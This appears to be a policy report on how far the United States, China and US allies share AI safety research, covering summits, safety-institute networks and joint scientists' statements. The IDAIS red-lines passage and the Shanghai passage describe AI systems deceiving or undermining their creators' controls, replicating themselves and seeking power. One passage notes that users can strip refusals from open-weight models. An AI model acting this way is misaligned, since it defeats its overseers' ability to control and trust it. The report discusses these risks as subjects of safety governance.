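### Beijing's terms

Before the September summit, Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, and Xiao warned that the United States would fill the gap, but China's general position on sharing was better known. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for the open flow of non-sensitive technical resources, such as the documentation open-source developers rely on. The plan's passage on safety supported sharing threat information and building platforms for exchange on AI safety.

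The word "non-sensitive" limits the offer, and each government can decide for itself what is sensitive. The Chinese plan still supports sharing technical material in principle, whereas the American plan of the same month did not support sharing it with China. The Chinese plan was also addressed to the whole world, so a Chinese company can follow it by releasing a well-documented open-weight model, without dealing with Washington.

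Xi made safety one of the four main parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where the World AI Cooperation Organization was launched. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and he asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control." He also wanted shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This part of the speech comes closest to research sharing, because common standards would require countries to compare their tests in some detail. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them developing countries.

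The October post from Yuyuan Tantian was more specific about the talks with the United States. It is not an official agenda, but it draws on conversations with people close to the negotiations. It named three realistic subjects for the November round:

- Both countries would work out how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.
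- They would settle the rules of the incident channel: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.
- They would place AI governance in a broader framework in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

Grading risks is partly a research problem. To decide that a model has reached a given level of danger, both sides need tests whose results mean the same thing in each country. The post does not call for such tests, but part of its argument for the channel is scientific, namely that reports are needed to build up a record of cases from which people can learn how the risks develop. That record would be useful to safety researchers on both sides if the governments let them see it.

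The request for a broader framework could cause disagreement because Washington wants a narrow arrangement between two countries, while some Chinese analysts worry that such a "G2" would damage China's standing as a voice for developing countries. The post also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could go first and build trust while the federal government moved slowly.

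### Bessent's offer to compare testing

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. His remarks appear in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

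The offer is a real change from May 2024, when an American official speaking before the Geneva talks ruled out technical collaboration. Bessent described an exchange about evaluation, though Bucknall and colleagues would class it as coordination because each country would keep testing its own models.

How much the discussions would involve depends on what Bessent meant by "best practices." The phrase could cover procedures, such as when in development to test a model, whether outsiders take part, and who can delay a release. American companies and CAISI already publish a good deal about these procedures. It could also cover the content of tests, such as prompting techniques or questions about biological weapons, which would be more useful to a Chinese developer. Bessent did not say which he meant, but procedures seem more likely, given that in June he had called China getting ahead the biggest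 risk in AI.

In the same speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems," but he warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) adds that either nation should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models." That wording puts the duty to warn on the country where the model was made. This duty would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer may not know who is running a copy or what the copy has done.

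A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian had wanted the November round to settle much the same questions.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

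Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, and should keep AI under human control. It mentions no research project or exchange of tests. According to the foreign ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence," but the account describes no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes noted.

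Trump told the wider APEC audience, however, that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches. They do differ over who should make rules, but a government can refuse international regulation and still tell a rival how it checks a model for dangerous abilities. Trump's objection does rule out the shared rules that Xi had asked for in July, and probably any common standard that would bind American companies.

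Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC the day after the meeting. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions." The first commitment would cover every such decision, including the choice of a target for a single drone, while the second covers only major actions. Bessent repeated the narrower version later in the interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

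Either version would go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, which he considered unrelated to competition. That view is reasonable for a promise to keep a human involved, which gives the other side no technical help. It is harder to defend for an exchange on testing, which would give some help to the makers of the models he called dangerous.

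### Which items concern research?

The two governments' statements from September to November overlap on talking and on warnings. They diverge on testing.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Does it involve safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | Only if the delegates choose to discuss it |
| Incident channel | Prompt warning of serious incidents involving a country's own models | A channel for AI-related incidents | It would carry facts about failures, but no agreed text requires a technical explanation |
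| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Absent from Xinhua's reports on both summits | Yes, it concerns evaluation methods |
| Human control | Bessent expects an exchange of practices, and reports a commitment on military decisions | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control | Possibly, if engineers explain how they control AI systems |
| Grading of risks | Not among the subjects Bessent listed | Proposed by Yuyuan Tantian, not by the government | Partly, because grades depend on comparable tests |

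Only the first two subjects appear in both governments' statements as things they have agreed to do. The only source for the exchange on testing, the one item that plainly concerns research, is a speech by one American official. Neither government promises in any of these statements to share a safety method or give access to a model.

Beijing's silence on testing need not mean it has refused. Its official accounts of these meetings are short, and Xi had asked for technical standards in July. But Chinese experts who worry about intelligence gathering would want to know what an exchange involved before their government announced one. China would also start from a weaker position, because American testers can download many of the best Chinese models and study them in full, while Chinese testers can at most query the leading American models from outside.

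### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks that both governments had promised for November. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count that meeting as the promised round. If so, the public result was Xi's general call for coordination and Bessent's account of the military understanding. Neither includes agreed risk levels, rules for the incident channel or an exchange of testing practices.

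In a November 24 opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the subject Bessent had raised two weeks earlier.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have to settle their tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Trade will therefore again take up time they could spend on AI.

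## Where have US allies placed China in their safety work?

America's allies have mostly included China in general statements and scientific reviews of AI risk, but not in joint work on testing models. Britain set this pattern at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. On the first day, China signed a declaration supporting shared research on AI safety, but it did not join the testing agreement that Britain announced the next day.

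### The argument over the invitation

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, confirmed in September 2023 that China would be welcome at Britain's AI safety summit, during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, HuffPost UK reported. He said the government's China policy was to protect British institutions, align with partners and engage where that served the national interest.

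UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave much the same reason a week before the summit, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

The loudest objections to Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China to the AI summit came from his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her argument that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She noted that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks, partly because of similar concerns. The Independent also quotes her as saying that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former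 party leader, thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak.

Truss's doubts about compliance matter less for a declaration with no enforceable duties. Her point about state control is more relevant to sharing research, because a technique that makes a model follow its developer's instructions could also help a government make it follow censorship rules.

### What China signed, and what it did not

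Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke alongside Gina Raimondo at the opening session of the UK AI Safety Summit on November 1, 2023. According to *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Wu defended the open release of AI models and said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. An American analyst took the second remark as a reference to US chip controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

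China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. However, the declaration leaves evaluation metrics and testing tools to each country's own policies, on which countries are to collaborate only "as appropriate". A government can cite the declaration to support research with China, but the declaration does not require it to share any tests.

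Sunak chaired a smaller meeting the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. None of the companies was Chinese. The governments planned to:

- work toward shared testing methods and, in time, shared standards
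- arrange joint research on the techniques of AI safety
- explore exchanges of skills and staff
- share test results, where this was safe, with other countries in which a model would be deployed.

These plans come much closer to sharing safety research than the declaration does. The last one has no political condition, so in principle it could cover results about a model released in China. But under the statement, outside testing would be done in collaboration with governments that have "aligned interests", and Sunak described the participants as "like-minded".

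Accounts differ on whether Wu attended the talks. Reuters reported on the day that no Chinese representatives had taken part. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry said the following day that Wu had attended, although Britain had not listed him and he was not in the group photograph. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), published by the University of Southampton, also places him at the closed-door meetings. The Reuters report may have reflected Britain's list.

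China would not have become a party to the agreement just by attending, and the Chinese ministry declined to explain why it had not backed the testing proposal. Britain may have excluded China, or China may have refused to join. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions among like-minded countries, which makes the first explanation more likely.

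In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), the British prime minister claimed to have proved wrong both those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never sign anything. China's signing of the summit declaration did disprove the second view. It is weaker evidence against the first, because Britain itself had reserved the technical work for a group without China.

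### The network of safety institutes

The second day's group later formed an international network. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls the network's founding document. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members, and Kenya took the remaining place. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All except Kenya had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley.

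Kenya's admission shows that the network could take in countries from outside the original group. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, discussed China's possible inclusion and tiered membership. Tiers could in theory let a country join discussions about standards without seeing sensitive test results.

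The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. A fact sheet from NIST, the agency that housed the American institute, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. It also announced a joint statement on assessing risks and the results of a first joint test. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in different languages and its tendency to add false details when summarizing text.

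The exercise was mainly meant to find out whether institutes in different countries would get comparable results from the same model. That is hard even among allies, because small differences in prompts or scoring can change a result. The model's parameters were public and the subjects tested were not especially dangerous, so a Chinese institute could have taken part with little risk to American secrets. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

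### Dropping "safety" from the name

The network continued after the change of government in Washington. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members, including the United States. The new name leaves out "safety", as the American center's had six months earlier.

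The members agreed in San Diego that testers should normally explain their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They did not settle how much to disclose when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

When the network met in Seoul in 2026, Canada's institute proposed being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding datasets on biological weapons or cyberattacks and knowledge of how to break a model's safeguards. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the proposal and announces the network's first guidance on best practice, which covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable, find errors and draw out a model's full abilities.

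The guidance is public, so Chinese testers can use it too. But China is not a member, so it misses the discussion behind the guidance, the staff exchanges, and any unpublished results that members share. Members, in turn, have no regular way to check their methods against those of CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, which test many of the Chinese models that people in allied countries download.

The Canadian institute did not base its limits on nationality either. Publishing a biological weapons dataset is risky no matter who reads it. A network that followed the proposal could share most of its methods with China while keeping the dangerous material within a small group.

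### Who signed at the later summits

The table follows the main documents from Bletchley to New Delhi.

| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Joined | Did not join |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on safety science, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
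| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

US allies split over the Paris summit declaration. Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the European Union signed it along with China, but Britain and the United States did not. A British government spokesperson said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, whereas US Vice President JD Vance had played down safety.

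The United States and China once again endorsed the same declaration in New Delhi, but its general language on secure and trustworthy AI committed neither to any joint research.

At a smaller session in New Delhi, Mathias Cormann, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), called for coordinated reporting of AI incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The speakers also discussed an international response center. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said that small states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems built elsewhere, so they need testing and common standards. China is not a member of the OECD, so a reporting system built by the organization would need a separate arrangement to cover Chinese incidents.

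### A scientific review that includes China

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest case of allied governments bringing China into safety science. Sunak proposed it before the Bletchley summit, taking the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Every country at the summit agreed to nominate experts. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, to lead the work, with an advisory panel of national representatives to support him, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

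Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences represented China for the first edition. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known computer scientists, served as a senior adviser. Their participation let Chinese scientists comment on how the report described the risks and the evidence for them, including evidence from American companies.

Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each named a representative to the panel for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed and had full control over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In their summary for Carnegie, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) call the report the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far.

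Governments did not control the text, so American researchers could contribute to this edition of the review even though the US government declined to endorse it. But that decision separated the United States from Britain and the other governments that still supported the review, which now lacked the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Since the report reviews only existing research, rivals can join easily but learn little from each other's unpublished work.

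### Research-security rules

Allied governments also restrict some research with Chinese institutions, regardless of what they sign at summits. Canada has one of the most specific rules. Under a policy announced in January 2024, its federal research agencies will not fund a project that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology if any of the project's researchers has ties to a listed foreign organization. The listed technologies include AI, and most of the organizations on the original list were Chinese institutions connected to the military or state security.

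The policy makes no general exception for safety research. A project that trains a model to follow instructions more reliably would probably count as advancing AI, while a comparison of how two countries define an incident probably would not. Canadian researchers can still work with Chinese institutions that are not on the list.

The European Union took a looser approach in May 2024. The Council, which represents the member governments, recommended that countries and universities assess the risks of each research partnership, including the risk that a foreign military could use the results. The recommendation does not name China, and it aims to keep research as open as possible. Universities in different member states may therefore reach different decisions about the same Chinese laboratory.

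Britain screens people as well as projects. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign researchers and postgraduate students, including Chinese citizens, need a certificate before working on subjects with possible military uses. Citizens of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the European Union are exempt. Like the Canadian policy, the scheme applies based on the technology and the person involved, so a university cannot avoid it by describing a machine-learning project as safety work.

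### The UN dialogue in Geneva

In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, whose remarks stressed AI adoption, economic growth and liberty (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The European Union put more weight on risk and on independent science. The EEAS statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) refers to "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness" as lessons from recent events in frontier AI. It does not mention China, but it was addressed to a meeting that included China. The published terms of the US-China incident channel do not require either country to warn Europe.

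Many US allies in Europe and Asia also disagreed with Washington over the UN's new scientific panel on AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, these allies and China voted in favor, while the United States voted against. Bengio, who already leads another international review of the evidence, is one of the panel's two chairs. The panel presented its first report in Geneva. The chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they feared this would politicize the findings.

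China's CAICT launched its own initiative that week at a separate UN summit in the same city. It asks organizations around the world to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models. Tanner and colleagues mention the initiative only briefly, but it is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the allied network and is open to foreign participants. An allied institute could easily test it by contributing benchmarks it has already published and seeing what CAICT contributes in return.

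Such an offer may appeal most to governments outside the network. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity above safety, while most other groups ranked safety first.

### Britain's position at the end of 2026

Of the allies, Britain has had the most visible contact with China over AI risks, but also some of the sharpest disputes. In October 2024 the Carnegie Endowment argued for more engagement between the two, noting that Britain's safety institute had become the model for others. In January 2026 Keir Starmer became the first British prime minister to visit Beijing since 2018. Xi asked him for joint research and industrial projects in AI and other fields, VOV World reported, and the request covered development in general, not only safety. The business agreements from the visit also covered AI, according to CFR (2026).

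Britain has pursued technical cooperation with Canada rather than China. In the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, published in October 2026, the two countries promise to share information on the risks and abilities of the most advanced models, exchange best practices in evaluation, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. These plans are close to the list from the second day of the Bletchley summit, but they involve only two governments, which trust each other.

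Relations with Beijing worsened a few weeks later, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it highly likely that China would frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Britain of politicizing cybersecurity and said the claim would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). She wanted countries to write new rules on the problem through the United Nations.

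The British government still wants to talk to China about AI risks. On December 5, Blaise Metreweli, who heads the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines with China on AI. She also asked developers, including those in the United States and China, to let independent testers examine their models before release, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026). The dangers she named included faster access to chemical and biological weapons and attacks on the cryptography that protects the economy. *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (Europeans TODAY, 2026) noted that she announced no agreement with Beijing.

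Her call for hotlines matches what Washington has already agreed with Beijing. The testing she requests would require more of Chinese companies than Bessent's proposed exchange of practices, because outsiders would examine the models themselves. Chinese developers have reason to be wary of such a request from the head of a foreign spy agency. A scientific body such as the UK AI Security Institute would be a more plausible partner, though it is also part of the British state.

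As president of the G20, Britain will soon be able to raise these ideas with the United States and China. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain should use the position to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and that it needs both countries' support. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes binding rules unlikely. Britain might get further by asking the two governments to extend their incident warnings to other countries, which would not require either to reveal how its models work.

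## What have scientists from both sides asked to have shared?

Scientists from China and the West have jointly asked for far more cooperation on AI safety than their governments have agreed to. In 2023 they asked for advances in safety to be "shared widely". By 2026 they were asking for narrower measures, such as warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks and free tools for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of a model.

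Most of these requests come from the five meetings of IDAIS, the unofficial dialogues on extreme risks from AI. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

### Oxford and Beijing

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. In its statement (IDAIS, 2023), nineteen signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and asked for public and private investment in it, "with advances in safety shared widely". They made no exception for rival countries, or for methods that also make models more powerful. No later IDAIS meeting has asked for such broad sharing.

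The signatories also wanted a worldwide network of institutes for safety research and governance. They asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit work in at least the same proportion. Most of their other requests concerned regulation within each country, such as registering powerful models and tracking incidents. Developers would have to give regulators their risk assessments, but the signatories did not ask regulators to share these with other countries.

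Four of the nineteen worked at Chinese institutions. None worked for a leading AI developer.

The second meeting, in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under its five red lines, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
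- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The Beijing group made more practical requests about research than the Oxford group, asking for visiting-researcher programs, in-depth workshops and a stronger technical network between countries. Visiting researchers can pick up know-how that never appears in a paper, so these programs could involve a good deal of sharing. The signatories also repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety. To enforce the red lines, they proposed making access to global markets depend on whether a country's regulations passed an international audit.

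The signatories in Beijing included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai); and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. No one from a leading American developer signed. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) questioned whether the red lines were realistic, because AI systems might already have crossed some of them or be about to.

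### Why Venice called safety a "global public good"

The phrase from Oxford became the theme of the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024. Economists call something a public good if, like a lighthouse, one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which had 31 signatories, did not define the term. It argued that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that nobody yet had the science to control very advanced systems. It therefore asked states to make safety "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

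This argument works best for the result of safety work. If no AI system causes a catastrophe, every country benefits, including those that did nothing to prevent one. But a company can keep an alignment method secret, and a method such as RLHF gives its owner a better product. A government could therefore accept that safety is a global public good and still refuse to share a particular method. The Venice signatories did not repeat the Oxford wording about sharing advances widely. They proposed three measures:

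- **Emergency preparedness.** National AI safety authorities would work through an international body. They would agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response.
- **Safety assurance.** Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to present a safety case, meaning an analysis strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release.
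- **Independent research on safety and verification.** New global funds would pay for safety research and for ways to check what developers, and later states, claim about their systems.

The request for verification research is the most specific about joint technical work. Regulators would first use the new methods to confirm a developer's test results and safeguards without exposing private information. States might later use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted international teams to develop these tools and try to break them, since a country is unlikely to trust a check that only its rival has examined.

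The signatories were less clear about who should pay. One passage of their statement lists governments and philanthropists as funders, to keep the research independent, while another adds corporations. Fortune (2024) reported that all three would contribute. The signatories wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice, the first employee of a leading American AI developer to do so. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also signed.

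### Shanghai and London

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people who build them. Earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. (Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of them.)

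IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists three requests in its summary. Developers should have to test their models rigorously and monitor them after release. Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers don't have to add safeguards later. The 32 signatories included two CAICT staff members.

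In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and turned to misuse by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Bengio, Yao and Zhang: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society") contains the full text of the group's statement. The signatories predicted that within a year, groups with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

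They were also more specific about what to share. They asked governments and industry to exchange indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, and the leading AI countries to arrange such exchanges across borders. They asked companies to tell each other which safeguards against biological misuse work best, and developers and researchers to release open-source tools for filtering the most dangerous biology out of a model's training data. These filters matter most for open-weight models, because users can remove a model's trained refusals after downloading it.

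The London group also wanted to limit the most dangerous biological datasets and AI capabilities to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, until wider defenses mature. It warned against advancing the means of attack as a byproduct of defensive biology research. It asked each leading country to build its own testing capacity and did not propose joint tests.

| Meeting | Shared or joint research | Money | Checks and warnings |
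|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Advances in safety, shared widely | A third of developers' AI research budgets, with matching effort from governments | Audits and incident tracking within each country |
| Beijing, 2024 | Visiting researchers and workshops | At least a third of AI research budgets | International audit of national rules |
| Venice, 2024 | Joint development of verification methods | Global funds, growing with AI spending | Incident reporting and contingency plans agreed between national authorities |
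| Shanghai, 2025 | Research on systems that are safe by design | Investment in that research | Red lines that countries can verify |
| London, 2026 | Best practices between companies, and open-source data filters | Sustained government funding | Cyber threat indicators shared among leading AI countries |

By London, the requests no longer included the spending target of one third, and they had become easier for a security official to accept. The United States and China both have reason to fear a criminal group with a powerful hacking model, and warning each other about one would reveal little about how either country trains its own models.

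### How Singapore drew up a shared research agenda

Singapore's government has brought together a larger group to answer the narrower question of which safety research is most needed. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met there on April 26, 2025, according to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that they came from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and that some represented OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

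The first edition of the Singapore Consensus covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), added society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. It followed a meeting on May 18 and 19, 2026, which opened three days after the end of Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing.

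The 2026 edition started from research proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar reviews. A steering committee and everyone at the conference received a draft, which then went through several rounds of comments and revision. The final text records broad agreement, but contributors did not vote on individual items. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers to anything.

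Even so, few other documents have contributors from such a mix of organizations. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed to the research agenda, as did staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The Chinese institutes included Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, Tsinghua and Fudan. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also had people on the list of contributors. Nobody listed was from DeepSeek, xAI or CAISI, the closest American counterpart to CAICT.

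All four IDAIS founders sit on the Consensus's steering committee, and eight of the committee's fourteen members had signed at least one IDAIS statement, so the Consensus is not independent confirmation of those statements.

### Why some safety work might give little advantage

Casper and Mindermann call some safety research an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors can collaborate on it with little risk to themselves. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They argue that nobody gains when an AI system fails or helps a criminal, and that a few well-known accidents could discourage people everywhere from using AI. The London signatories similarly pointed out that Chernobyl damaged the nuclear industry far beyond the Soviet Union.

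The Consensus gives certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards, evaluations, and agreed risk thresholds as examples of what could be shared. Two developers can use the same definition of a dangerous level of hacking ability without either revealing how its model reached that level. The Consensus also supports research on chip-based mechanisms that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a promise without exposing proprietary information.

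The Consensus makes an exception for "sensitive intellectual property" but does not define the term. A developer could use it to withhold almost any training method, much as a government could use the word "non-sensitive" in China's 2025 action plan. This vagueness may help explain why employees of rival companies could sign the same text.

The claim about competitive advantage also needs more evidence than the Consensus provides. It cites the study by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, but Bucknall and Siddiqui also contributed to the Consensus. The aviation comparison has a weakness too. American and European regulators can ground either company's planes, so both manufacturers have a strong reason to report and fix faults. No regulator has that power over both American and Chinese AI developers, and the two governments also worry about each other's military use of AI.

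Sharing research would not solve every problem the contributors describe. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, for example, they consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt it. A Chinese or American company that ignores a published safeguard might also ignore one it received through a joint project.

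### Which requests governments and laboratories took up

The founders of IDAIS believe their work has influenced policy. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin says many governments, including China's, have referred to the statements when forming policies and regulations. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also credits the first two statements with informing later official negotiations. Neither remark names a specific rule or clause that came from a statement.

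The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is the closest match to what the scientists requested. The Venice group had asked national authorities to report incidents to each other, and the London group had asked the United States and China to work together on cyber threats. The channel followed these requests, but Geopolitechs attributes much of Washington's renewed interest in AI talks to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Singapore contributors had asked leaders that summer to agree on "information sharing and research collaboration". The two governments' September announcements cover information sharing but include no joint research.

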